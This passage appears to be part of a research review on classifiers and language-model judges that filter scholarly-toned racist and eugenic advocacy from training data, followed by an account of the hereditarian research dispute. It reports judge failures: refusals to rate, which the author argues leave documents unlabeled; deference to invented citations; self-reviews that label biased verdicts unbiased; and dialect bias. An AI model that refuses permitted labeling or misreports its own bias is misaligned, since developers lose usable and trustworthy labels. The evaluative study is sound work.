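HarmFormer's overall F1 score is 0.85, but it scores 0.61 on ideological harm and 0.51 on hate and violence, the two categories where racist and eugenic essays belong. Its score of 0.91 on sexual content accounts for much of the high overall score.

HarmFormer's test labels also came from the prompt, so the two sets of errors combine. If the prompt finds 57% of ideological harm and HarmFormer finds 57% of what the prompt finds, HarmFormer finds about a third of the total (0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.32), plus anything it catches that the prompt missed.

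The category figures may understate recall for a developer who drops every page the prompt flags as Toxic in any category. Weighted by the number of Toxic pages in each category, the prompt's five recall figures average about 0.70, but its recall for Toxic pages as a whole is 0.79. This suggests that the prompt missed some pages in one category but flagged them in another, so the developer would still drop them. The figure of 0.57 is also imprecise, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way even if it is based on all fifty Toxic pages in the category.

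Retraining HateBERT on the prompt's labels raised its recall from 29% to 78%, nearly as high as HarmFormer's. The labels therefore seem to matter much more than the choice of small model. Better labels for scholarly advocacy might improve an ordinary classifier a good deal, but the result also suggests that a classifier will reproduce errors in the labels it is trained on.

The prompt had trouble with reporting pages, which describe an incident or repeat someone's hateful statement without justifying it. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages of this kind. The historian's account of Durnford repeats a harmful statement in the same way, so HarmFormer might flag it even though the taxonomy puts it under Topical.

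The prompt also worked much less well on other models. Its overall recall fell from 0.79 on GPT-4o to 0.55 on Gemini 2 Flash (about the same as Perspective's), 0.23 on Gemma 2 27B, and 0.03 on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The researchers had expected a drop because they tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. The R1 figure is so low that some of the answers may have been in a format the software couldn't read. The SafeLM developers had this problem with small Llama models, which produced malformed output about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a developer who adopts the prompt now will probably run it on a different model and should retest it on human-labelled pages.

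The researchers ran the prompt over samples of three corpora. It labelled about 0.2% of pages in Common Crawl, 0.5% in C4 and 0.6% in FineWeb as Toxic for ideological harm, and 0.7%, 1.6% and 2.1% as Topical. Both kinds of page were two to three times as common in C4 and FineWeb, which had already been filtered with word lists, address lists or heuristics, as in the raw crawl. The samples come from different crawls, so they don't show the same pages before and after filtering. But one would expect this pattern if the filters removed a lot of junk and pornography and didn't distinguish pages that discussed an ideology from pages that promoted it.

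Celadon has a similar weakness on race. Arnett and colleagues tested it on about 133,000 passages that Llama had labelled, of which 2,565 had a 3 for race and origin. Celadon gave 64% of these a 3 but gave 544 of them, or 21%, a 0, which means no racism at all and was its most common score when it disagreed with Llama. On religion and on gender, it gave a 0 to only 11 or 12% of the 3s. Llama may have graded some of the 544 too harshly. One published example of a 3 for race is mainly a complaint that northerners held most of the federal offices, though it also objects to Black appointees.

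A document's treatment then depends on the sum of its five scores. A total of 7 or more marks it as toxic, and a language model may rewrite it. A total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 with zeros elsewhere, counts as mild, and the document stays in with a content warning. All other documents stay in unchanged.

If Durnford's essay scored 3 for race, 3 for ability because of its claims about Orveth children, and 1 for violence, its total would be 7. With only the 3 for race, it would stay in full with a warning, which might be reasonable for a historical document if the warning were accurate. With a 2 for race and a 1 for ability, it would stay in without a warning. The difference between a 2 and a 3, where the rubric mixes tone with promotion, therefore matters a good deal.

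### Later uses of Celadon's labels

Celadon's developers designed it for Common Corpus, a large collection of mostly public-domain text, and applied it there. *Common Corpus* (2025) cautions that the classifier may not work on web text without adaptation. Celadon could therefore be more useful for a scanned copy of Grant or Stoddard than for a newsletter post from last year.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, adapted the labels to the web. It used ToxicCommons to train a new classifier for each language, and added a set of Chinese comments about sexuality. Each classifier gives a document a single toxicity score, and *Apertus* removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each language. This method is simple to run, but it always removes 5%, however much harmful text a language contains, and it loses the distinction between levels 2 and 3. To be removed,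 an essay would have to score higher than 95% of web documents in its language, on a scale that also covers violence and religious insults. No published figures show whether essays like Durnford's score that high.

Celadon scores text from 0 to 3 in each category, and a 3 means overt promotion of hatred or of one group's superiority. *The German Commons* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed German text, reports running Celadon on a sample of paragraphs. It wrongly describes the scale in each category as running from 0 to 7 and treats scores up to 3 as non-toxic. It reports that no paragraph scored above 3, but none could have. The useful finding is that about 95% of paragraphs scored 0 on average, though some of the rest could overtly promote hatred or one group's superiority.

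### The documents nobody checked

The SafeLM developers tested their classifiers on pages that GPT-4o-mini had graded. The classifier they released found 66% of the pages graded 3 or higher. For their own work, they combined a similar classifier with a prompted Qwen model and used the higher of the two scores, which found 75%. Llama Guard found 26% and a profanity checker 9%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini on a rubric about suitability, so they don't show how many racist essays the classifier would find.

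*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the largest published check of the released classifier. In August 2026, the project used SafeLM scores to prepare a corpus of about 500 million documents and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded samples of the flagged documents. It confirmed the top score for only 2.7% of the 975 documents that had received it. In a second sample of 1,000 documents that had scored 3 or 4, it lowered 85% of the 3s and 98% of the 4s.

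Both samples came from the 4.7% of documents that the classifier had flagged. As the paper acknowledges, the audit did not measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed among the other 95.3%, and misses are the errors that matter most for scholarly advocacy. The developers had set a low threshold to catch more harmful text, but a classifier can flag far too much and still miss Durnford's essay. The classifier flagged source code and safety data sheets, which suggests that it sometimes responds to the wrong features, not that it is sensitive to subtle harm.

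Checking a random sample of the unflagged documents would hardly help measure the miss rate. If one in 10,000 were an essay like Durnford's, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. Someone would have to collect known essays of this kind and run the classifier on them.

### The reading window

Every small classifier can process only a limited amount of text at once. A 6,000-word essay is roughly 8,000 tokens, well beyond these scorers' limits.

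| Scorer | Limit | Approximate length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, as Mendu and colleagues ran it | 500 characters | 80 |
| HateBERT | 512 tokens | 380 |
| Celadon | 512 tokens | 380 |
| HarmFormer | 1,024 tokens | 770 |
| SafeLM classifier, released version | 2,048 tokens | 1,500 |

The paper on Celadon gives its limit as 512 characters, but software of this kind normally counts tokens, so "characters" is probably a mistake. If the limit is in fact 512 characters, Celadon's window is about as short as Perspective's.

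The simplest way to handle a document longer than the limit is to cut it off there, as Celadon's training software does. A scorer that kept only the first 1,024 tokens of the essay would process about an eighth of it. Durnford might fill those pages with school records and the history of remedial teaching, and recommend preventing births only in his conclusion. Even a perfect classifier would then pass the essay, because the part it scored would only discuss education.

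The alternative is to split the document into pieces, score each one, and take the highest score. Mendu and colleagues did this with Perspective, and the SafeLM developers did it with their small classifiers. With this method the normative step gets scored, but separately from the argument leading to it. The Durnford excerpt quoted earlier is under 500 characters, so its claim, inference and recommendation would fit into a single piece. In a full essay they might be many pages apart.

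Splitting documents into pieces makes historians' work particularly hard to score correctly. A book about the Orveth sterilisations might quote two pages of Durnford after a sentence that names and criticises him. A piece from the middle of the quotation would contain only Durnford's words, so no classifier could tell it from the same passage in his original essay.

Taking the highest score also makes false alarms more likely as documents get longer. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *e* of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags a harmless document of *n* pieces is

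1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 1% per piece, an 8,000-token article split into 16 pieces has a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. An 80,000-word book makes about 208 pieces and has an 88% chance. Real errors cluster in particular documents, so the figures would be lower in practice, but long histories would still be at greater risk than short web pages.

A longer window would ease both problems, but in the one direct comparison, doubling the window of the model behind HarmFormer from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its recall only from 0.79 to 0.81. Most of the Toxic pages in that test were probably not long arguments. Pornographic pages and drug advertisements are usually recognisable from their opening lines, so the test is weak evidence of how much a longer window would help with essays whose recommendation comes at the end.

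Large language models can process a whole essay at once, which removes the window problem, although the essay's tone may influence their judgments. The obstacle is computing time. Arnett and colleagues measured 205 minutes for Llama to label 100,000 passages on one high-end processor, and 5 minutes for Celadon. At those rates, 500 million passages would take Llama about 17,000 processor-hours and Celadon about 420, and full essays would take longer. Llama's total is a lot for a university group but probably manageable for a leading AI company. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* estimates that a 120-billion-parameter model could write a short comment on each of 102 million documents in about 10,800 hours, with each document cut to 1,920 tokens.

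Arnett and colleagues propose a compromise in which Celadon scores every document and a large model rescores only those that Celadon marks as toxic. This saves nearly all the cost and corrects many false alarms. But documents that Celadon scores as 0 never reach the large model, and in their test these included about a fifth of the passages with the highest grade for racism.

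## How language-model judges respond to scholarly tone

If tone sways a large model, the error can reach documents that the large model never scores, because cheap scorers such as HarmFormer and Celadon learned from a large model's labels. Suppose that the teacher model's label for a document *x* is

*t*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) + *e*

where *g* is the correct grade, *b* is an error the teacher makes every time it labels text of that kind, and *e* is a random error. A student that minimises its squared error learns the average label for each kind of text it can distinguish. With enough labels the random errors cancel out, but *b* stays.

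In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) proved for one family of statistical models that a student model copying a teacher with a fixed bias keeps a constant error, however many examples it sees, if the student works on different data. Their remedy uses the teacher to estimate the student's errors, but it requires some examples with true labels, and few exist for scholarly advocacy. A student may even amplify a bias that remains in its teacher, according to *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025). So if a teacher grades calm essays too leniently, collecting more labels from it won't correct the student's error.

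### Rating Salter's argument

The closest published test is by Scarso and colleagues, from July 2026. They wrote a short version of Salter's argument and asked models from four companies to rate its reliability from 0 to 100. They instructed the models to act as an impartial scientific evaluator, to "ignore political, moral, or cultural considerations", and to answer with a single number. As controls, they added a textbook summary of natural selection and a claim that children inherit the muscles their parents built by exercise.

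They tested more than 25 model versions over four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026, each time using both the companies' public websites and their APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model. Every model rated the textbook summary between 95 and 100 on average and the claim about muscles between 0 and 5. The ratings of Salter's argument varied far more. The table gives the API results from the main round, in late November 2025, with up to 20 runs per model.

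| Model | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 54.0 | 11.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.9 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Grok 3 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 25.0 each | 0.0 |
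| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 16.2 to 19.0 | 2.3 to 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 each | 0.0 |

Grok's two fast versions, which power the default chatbot on X, rated the argument as mostly reliable. Grok 3 and Grok 4 rated it about as low as other companies' models did, so a developer can't choose a teacher model based only on which company made it. The paper reports that the fast versions' ratings were two to five times higher than those of all other models, but their rating of 70 is only about 1.6 times Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 45.

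The reasoning variants of the fast models, which work through a problem before answering, gave ratings 16 to 24 points lower than the default versions. They were also much less consistent, with individual ratings from 25 to 75, while the default versions gave almost the same high number every time. A developer who checked a teacher model only by repeating the question would therefore have preferred the default version, which had the larger error.

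Ratings on the websites often differed from those through the API. In February, Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the web it gave 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction, because the variants that explained their answers on the web never gave a zero. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings were higher on the web, where it averaged 35.7, than through the API, where it gave 15. Web ratings sometimes changed while API ratings didn't. Grok 4's web ratings ranged from 10 to 92 in October but had settled around 71 two weeks later, with no announced version change, while its API average stayed at 24.8.

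Companies add hidden instructions on their websites and may route requests to different versions of a model. Developers who label documents normally use an API, so the API figures matter more here, but they can also change. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 63.3 through the API in the first round and 40.0 in the third, less than a month later. The first round was exploratory, so different procedures may explain some of that drop, but a developer would be wise to retest a teacher before each large labelling run.

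Two models sometimes refused to give a rating. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web, on the grounds that a number would lend scientific credibility to a loaded framing, but it gave 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused through the API in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. Their successors did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 15 on the web, and GPT-5.2 Chat averaged 24.5 through the API.

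Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response, because any number places the claim on the same scale as established science. That is reasonable for a chatbot talking to the public, but in a labelling run a refusal leaves the document without a label. If the developer then discards the document, the small classifier gets fewer examples of the text it most needs to be trained on. Opus 4.6's rating of 15 would be more useful than a refusal.

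The study shows that models disagree about a polished piece of pseudoscience, but not that the polish caused the high ratings, because it used a single statement and had no crude version for comparison. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on later ones.

The ratings also measure credibility rather than harm. The claim about inherited muscles got the lowest ratings, but it harms nobody. Durnford's proposal to prevent Orveth births is a recommendation, so it can't be rated true or false. The prompt also told the models to set aside moral considerations, which a judgment of harm depends on. A model that gave Salter's argument a 15 might still label an essay based on it as ordinary discussion, and Grok 4.1 Fast might label the same essay correctly if asked about harm.

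### Citations and confident wording

Other researchers have changed a text's presentation while keeping its content fixed, which isolates tone better. *BiasScope* (2026) defines authority bias as a judge's tendency to rely on prestigious sources, or on phrases such as "studies show", rather than on the content's accuracy and logic. Durnford's bracketed references could trigger this bias.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues measured how scholarly tone affects language-model judges. They gave three models 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and asked them to pick the better one. In one test, the wrong answers contained invented citations and institutions, along with scholarly jargon, while the correct answers were plain. In another, the wrong answers sounded certain and the correct ones hesitant. The table shows how often each judge chose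 the correct answer.

| Judge | Fake citations | Fake citations, after a warning | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

With fake citations, Gemma did no better than guessing. There are no results for the same answers without embellishment, but the questions in both tests came from the same collection, so the last column is a rough baseline. Against that baseline, scholarly trappings reduced accuracy far more than a confident tone did.

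A sentence in the prompt warning the judge about this bias helped all three models, and a similar one would be easy to add to a labelling prompt. But the test may overstate how well the warning works. Only wrong answers had citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with citations would have scored perfectly. Such a judge might also mark down a historian's account of Durnford because it has references.

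Asking the judge to review its own verdict worked less well than the warning. Of the 106 questions that Opus 4.6 got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review 28. In a typical review, the model identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased and kept it.

Citations can also make a model less likely to accept a claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims with real and invented references. Invented references made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to accept false claims, by 6.5 to 14 percentage points for Claude Haiku and Llama. They made the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini more likely to accept them, by up to 4.6 points. When the claim was true, an invented reference increased errors in all seven models. The journal's prestige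 made almost no difference. If the same holds for judges, a reference to *Mankind Quarterly* could have as much effect as one to a leading journal, unless the model has learned *Mankind Quarterly*'s reputation. But the models in this test were answering questions, and they may behave differently when they grade documents.

Confident wording seems to matter more when there is no simple fact to check. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, producing a confident and a hesitant version of each. Six other models reviewed both versions, and all six scored the confident one higher more often than the hesitant one. GPT-5.5 favored the confident version in 20% of cases and the hesitant one in 8%, with ties on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the confident version in 40% of cases and the hesitant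 one in 6%, and in 21% of cases it would have accepted only the confident version.

Hedges accounted for most of the effect. Adding them to confident papers clearly lowered scores, but adding emphatic words to hesitant papers didn't reliably raise them. This is mildly reassuring, since authors like Durnford hedge a good deal. However, the hesitant papers had about 14 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and few essays are that cautious. The hesitant versions also strayed slightly further from the original content, which could explain a little of the difference.

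Judges can also miss bad reasoning whatever its style. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 600 research ideas and made versions with extra substance, with the substance removed, or with logical flaws. Judges gave the stronger version a higher score in only 50.4% of pairs, though ties counted as failures, so 50.4% is not quite the same as guessing. The figure was slightly higher, at 55.4%, when the weaker version also had persuasive packaging, which suggests the judges mainly struggled to recognise weak substance. Adding a small model that described each text's style raised the figures to 75.9% and 89.9%.

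This matters for rubrics that depend on spotting pseudoscience, as HarmFormer's does. Models may also overrate the credibility of generics, the kind of sentence Durnford would use. A generic makes a claim about a whole category without giving numbers, such as "Orveth children fall behind at school". *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that two leading models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, as more credible than either experts or laypeople did.

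A detailed rubric may help model judges. In *PseudoBench* (2026), three models and one person graded 100 machine-written pseudoscientific reports on 14 criteria, including the quality of each report and how persuasively it supported a misleading claim. The models agreed closely with the person, with a weighted kappa of 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judges could therefore measure how persuasive pseudoscience was, but they didn't have to distinguish it from sound research.

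### Standard English and African American Vernacular English

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked models to judge toxicity, which none of those experiments did. He wrote 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, with the same content. Nineteen models from nine organisations then answered yes-or-no questions about each version. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers when the text was in African American Vernacular English.

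| Question | Change in "yes" answers, percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77.4 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −68.8 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15.3 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9.1 | 18 of 19 |

Some of the first gap may come from the question itself, since many people use "professional" to mean something close to "in standard English". Törnberg would not accept that as an excuse, because the dialect has consistent rules of its own and is no less professional. The toxicity gap is harder to excuse, because the models called more of the messages toxic when the dialect changed, even though the content was the same.

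This applies most directly to harmless text. An Orveth woman who described her sterilisation in a stigmatised dialect might get a worse harm score than if she had used standard English, as well as the lower quality score discussed earlier.

The implication for Durnford is weaker because Törnberg compared two everyday ways of speaking, neither of which resembles a journal article. A penalty for one dialect doesn't show that models favour academic prose over ordinary standard English. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that papers with features of non-native English scored about the same as papers with features of native English, so models don't penalise every departure from the most prestigious style. Dialect also greatly changed the models' judgements of the author but had a much smaller effect on their toxicity verdicts, so a judge could rate Durnford as highly educated and still detect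 what he recommends.

### The same hostility as a reasoned argument

Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) came closer to testing that in *SoftHateBench*. They collected hateful posts, extracted the position behind each one, and used software to turn it into a polite argument, producing 4,745 texts about 28 groups. Each text contains a widely shared value and a claim about the group. One might say that people who raise the crime rate harm a town, and that the Orveth raise the crime rate in this one. The reader has to supply the rule that whatever causes harm should be controlled, and the conclusion that the Orveth should be expelled.

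Older hate speech classifiers, general-purpose language models and specialised safety models all did substantially worse on these texts than on the open hostility. Detection improved when the researchers supplied the missing steps of the argument. These results are the best evidence so far that language-model judges, as well as simple classifiers, can miss hostility when it is presented as reasoning.

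It still overstates the effect of tone for an essay like Durnford's. The polite texts are less explicit as well as more civil, because they leave out their conclusion, while Durnford's essay states its own. The researchers also kept only texts that passed a safety filter, which would make them harder for similar systems to catch. Salter, who only implies his recommendation, is a better match for these texts.

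Judges sometimes miss hostility that is fairly open. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the example of a comment that calls Somalis the least successful immigrants in Canada's history and asks why anyone would want more of them. The comment contains no slur or threat, and at least one model marked it safe, although it was unsafe under the test's criteria.

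### Claimed expertise and repeated questions

Scholarly authors often mention their credentials, and a label of expertise can influence a judge. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models choosing between two answers favoured answers labelled as an expert's most, followed by those attributed to a human, an AI model and an unknown source. An author's biography at the top of an essay might have a similar effect, though the models in this study were judging quality, not harm.

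Expertise seems to add little on toxicity. Researchers at Meta tested nine models in August 2026 for *Jagged Judges* (2026). One task used 100 short statements from ToxiGen, chosen because they were contestable. After a model gave its verdict, the researchers challenged it for up to ten turns and counted how often it changed that verdict. Normally, only a move of two or more points on the five-point scale counted as a change. The table gives the averages.

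| Challenge | Toxic or not toxic | Five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 18.8% | 10.2% |
| An argument for the opposite verdict | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Such an argument, credited to an expert with 15 years' experience | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Three reviewers who all disagree | 25.1% | 19.3% |

Crediting the argument to an expert raised the rate by 2.3 points on one scale and lowered it by 1.7 on the other, so the credential made hardly any difference. Asking the model whether it was sure had about as much effect. Three reviewers who agreed had more effect, which is a little worrying because circular citation often makes one opinion look like several. But these experts and reviewers were commenting on the model's verdict. Nobody tested a toxic text whose own author claimed to be an expert, as is the case with most scholarly advocacy.

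A labelling pipeline also doesn't challenge the judge's verdicts, so their stability without a challenge is more relevant. When the researchers repeated the request, 5.1% of the toxicity verdicts changed on the two-way scale and 1.1% on the five-point scale. Adding a meaningless string of characters to the prompt raised these rates to 8.3% and 1.8%. The rates would probably be lower on ordinary documents, because the researchers picked difficult ones. A graded scale therefore seems better for labelling, although its threshold for counting a change was more forgiving.

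The best predictor of an unstable verdict was disagreement among the nine models before any challenge. A developer could therefore have several models label each document and send the disputed ones to people. This would catch many doubtful cases but not errors that the models share, such as the one 18 of 19 models made in Törnberg's test.

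## Telling advocacy from legitimate scholarship

Human review of disputed documents helps only if the reviewers can tell advocacy from legitimate scholarship on related subjects. The texts most easily mistaken for advocacy are histories of eugenics, collections of primary sources, critiques of race science, genetics papers, and bioethics papers on embryo selection. Each kind has a feature that usually, but not always, distinguishes it from advocacy.

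### Texts that resemble advocacy

Historians of eugenics have to quote eugenicists. *Christianity and Eugenics*, a study of religion in the British and American eugenics societies, quotes a "Eugenics Credo" from the mid-1950s in which the American eugenicist Frederick Osborn complained that social scientists encouraged the popular belief "that all races are 'the same'". In 1966 Osborn told a correspondent that science had disproved Anglo-Saxon superiority, and the study uses the credo to show that the movement had not dropped race as early as he later implied. Attribution and commentary distinguish the history from the credo, but attribution alone isn't enough, because an admirer could also quote Osborn by name and present him as a neglected prophet.

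Source readers, which collect original documents for students, contain much less commentary. An editor might print twenty pages of Galton after a half-page introduction, and only that introduction distinguishes the book from a reprint. Extraction software may lose the introduction, or the editor may agree with the documents. *Studying Correlations between Genetic Variation and Test Score Gaps* (Connor and Fuerst, 2024) reprints thirteen papers, six of them from *Mankind Quarterly*. Its introduction presents the thirteen papers as strong evidence that genes cause part of the gap in test scores between racial groups.

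Critics of race science must state the argument they reject. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* spends a paragraph on how people reason from skin colour to supposed racial differences in "temperament and mental ability", and calls that reasoning fallacious in the sentence just before it. If a scorer's window started after that sentence, it would contain a compact case for the view the paper attacks. Explicit rejection is usually a sign of legitimate scholarship, but a writer can reject one argument for a racial hierarchy and then offer another. For example, someone could dismiss Durnford's school records as poor evidence and propose a better study to justify the same policy.

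Population and behavioural geneticists measure human variation without saying how anyone should be treated because of it. *Genetic and Environmental Variation in Continuous Phenotypes in the ABCD Study* is ordinary behavioural genetics, but it also recounts the history of forced sterilisation and so contains much of the vocabulary of a eugenic essay. The lack of recommendations doesn't reliably distinguish such work from race science, because many race-science papers recommend nothing either. The two literatures also share methods, such as admixture regression, which relates a trait to the proportions of a person's ancestry from different continents. Epidemiologists use it to study asthma and diabetes, and Connor and Fuerst's contributors use it to study test scores.

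Journals can also struggle to tell advocacy from scholarship. Wu (2023) writes in *The genetics of race differentiation* that a journal accepted a study of gene activity in Uyghur genomes, then declined it just before publication with only a vague reference to a task force on injustice in genetics. Wu is an editor at the journal that published the study instead, so this is one side's account. Other journals have rejected or retracted research on Uyghur DNA because they doubted that the donors could freely consent. Yudell and Hammonds (2024), in *What it means to abandon race in science?*, describe a milder case in which critics objected to a figure in *Nature* that used racial categories to represent genetic diversity in a large American health study. A harm scorer should keep both papers, whatever their faults.

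Bioethics papers on embryo selection make recommendations. In 2001 the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that parents who can choose among embryos should select the child they expect to have the best life, and that they may consider genes linked to intelligence. A scorer that looks for a step from heredity to "should" would find one here. His argument differs from eugenic advocacy because the parents choose and no group loses any rights. Some disability scholars reply that such advice itself devalues disabled people, so even this case is open to argument. A paper clearly becomes eugenic advocacy when it says whom the state should discourage from having children, for example by proposing a tax on births to parents with low test scores, even if it appears in a bioethics journal.

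### The dispute over hereditarian research

Scholars disagree most about hereditarian research. Winegard and Anomaly (2020) define its hypothesis the same way for differences in height and in intelligence, and its defenders say that people who call it "scientific racism" are judging an empirical question by its politics. In a 2020 article that Connor and Fuerst reprint, the philosopher Nathan Cofnas calls the opposite view, that all groups have the same average potential, "an empirically testable claim".

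Cofnas argues that truth has value in itself and that policies built on a false assumption can waste money. His main example is Head Start, an American preschool programme. He estimates that the government spent about $200 billion on it, and he says it had no detectable lasting effect. Even if he is right, a programme can fail for many reasons, so the failure would be weak evidence about genes. He has a better reply to the philosopher Janet Kourany, who compared research on group differences to publishing instructions for making deadly viruses. He writes that virologists can withhold a recipe and openly say why, but suppressing this research would require people to pretend that science had already settled the question.

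The sociologist Noah Carl argues in *The Fallacy of Equating the Hereditarian Hypothesis with Racism* that if the hypothesis is racist in itself, evidence for it would seem to justify racism. He thinks this is a mistake, because no finding about average differences settles how people ought to treat one another. He suggests that critics should censure researchers for objectionable moral conclusions and not for scientific beliefs. Haier (2020), in an editorial for *Intelligence*, likewise wrote that data on group differences "are not inherently racist", but accepted that racists use and misrepresent them.

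The two sides also disagree about how much research the controversy has prevented. Cofnas lists dismissals and threats, and quotes the psychologist James Flynn, who favoured environmental explanations, as saying that universities never seem to have money to test for genetic differences. Jackson and Winston (2021), in *The Mythical Taboo on Race and Intelligence*, argue that there is no taboo, because hereditarians have published so much since 1969 and others have cited and discussed their work so often. Carl and Woodley of Menie (2024) reply that the taboo is real and that Jackson and Winston's article is an example of it. Bird, Jackson and Winston (2024), in *Confronting Scientific Racism in Psychology*, count more than 350 articles and books since 2012 that attribute racial differences partly or mainly to genes. This volume of work rules out effective suppression, but authors may still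 suffer personally for publishing.

A current case at Ghent University in Belgium fits both descriptions. Daily Nous' *Faculty & Students at Ghent Call for Resignation of “Race Science” Philosopher* (2026) reports that 48 members of the department that hired Cofnas asked how his public statements could comply with the university's code of ethics. An open letter accused him of spreading racist pseudoscience. More than 120 scholars, led by the philosophers Peter Singer, Francesca Minerva and Jeff McMahan, then defended his right to make controversial claims without endorsing them, and the rector let the appointment stand. Cofnas has since lost his teaching duties during a preliminary disciplinary inquiry. But the university opened that inquiry after he made public remarks about another academic, according to The Brussels Times' *Ghent University extends disciplinary measures against philosopher*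 (2026).

### The quality of the evidence

The critics' best argument concerns the evidence. Connor and Fuerst's contributors find that Americans with more African ancestry score lower on average, and they interpret this as support for a partly genetic cause. But ancestry in the United States also goes with poverty, segregation and discrimination. Suppose that a test score depends on ancestry *A* and on hardship *H*:

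score = *βA* + *γH* + other causes

Suppose also that average hardship rises by *δ* for each unit of *A*. If researchers leave *H* out of the regression, their estimate for ancestry is not *β* but

*β* + *γδ*

Hardship lowers scores, so *γ* is negative. With *δ* positive, the estimate is negative even if ancestry has no genetic effect (*β* = 0).

Some of these researchers adjust for parents' education, but Bird and colleagues reply that this leaves out family wealth, school quality, residential segregation and exposure to toxins. One study also adjusted for skin colour, to allow for prejudice against darker skin, but it predicted the colour from DNA with a method that works poorly for people of mixed ancestry. Connor and Fuerst concede that no single paper controls for every possible confounder and say that the strength of the evidence lies in the accumulated results. Accumulation helps when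 studies have different weaknesses, but studies that all omit the same hardships will all be wrong in the same direction.

Comparisons of DNA across populations have a similar problem. A search for genes associated with chopstick use would find variants that are more common in East Asia but have nothing to do with skill. In 2021, Bird used a method that reduces such biases to test for natural selection on cognitive traits between African and European populations, and found no evidence of it. Cofnas himself wrote in 2020 that the evidence then available did not decisively show that racial differences were genetic.

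Another common objection is weaker. In *More Than Provocative, Less Than Scientific*, a commentary on Cofnas's article, Larsen, De Cruz and colleagues argue that it assumes the human species divides into biologically discrete races, which genetics has refuted. They are right about the genetics, but the hypothesis doesn't need discrete races, because overlapping populations can still differ on average, as they do in height. It still needs good evidence that genes cause the difference.

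The American Society of Human Genetics' *Statement Regarding Concepts of “Good Genes” and Human Genetics* (2020) states that "humans cannot be divided into biologically distinct subcategories or races". It finds no scientific evidence for claims of superiority based on ancestry, and adds that education, environment, wealth and access to health care often shape people's lives more than genes do. The American Association of Physical Anthropologists stated in 2019, in a passage that Larsen and colleagues quote, that genetic variants do not map clearly onto socially recognised racial groups. After the Buffalo shooting, the genetics society's *Statement Regarding the Warping of Genetic Knowledge to Feed Racist Ideology* (2022) condemned the gunman's misuse of genetics.

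Cofnas points to anonymous surveys in which most experts on intelligence attributed part of the racial gap in IQ to genes. Those surveys record the opinions of the intelligence researchers who chose to answer, and Jackson and Winston dispute what the surveys establish. Someone can also reject the genetic hypothesis without rejecting intelligence research. Turkheimer (2017), in *Charles Murray is once again peddling junk science about race and IQ*, accepts that IQ tests measure something meaningful and that genes contribute to differences between individuals, but rejects the inference that genes therefore contribute to differences between racial groups.

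### From findings to policy

Hereditarian researchers often say that they report facts and leave policy to others. Bird and colleagues call this only partly true. They cite a 2013 article in which the psychologist Heiner Rindermann wrote that if an employer cannot get reliable information about an applicant, using information about the applicant's group is "rational and ethically acceptable". That is a normative claim, and Carl's own rule would allow critics to censure it. Bird and colleagues also quote a 2012 article by Helmuth Nyborg that warns of immigration from "super-fertile low-IQ non-Western countries". They make no assumption about whether such authors are personally racist. They define "scientific racism" as the use of science to create and justify a lasting biological hierarchy of races.

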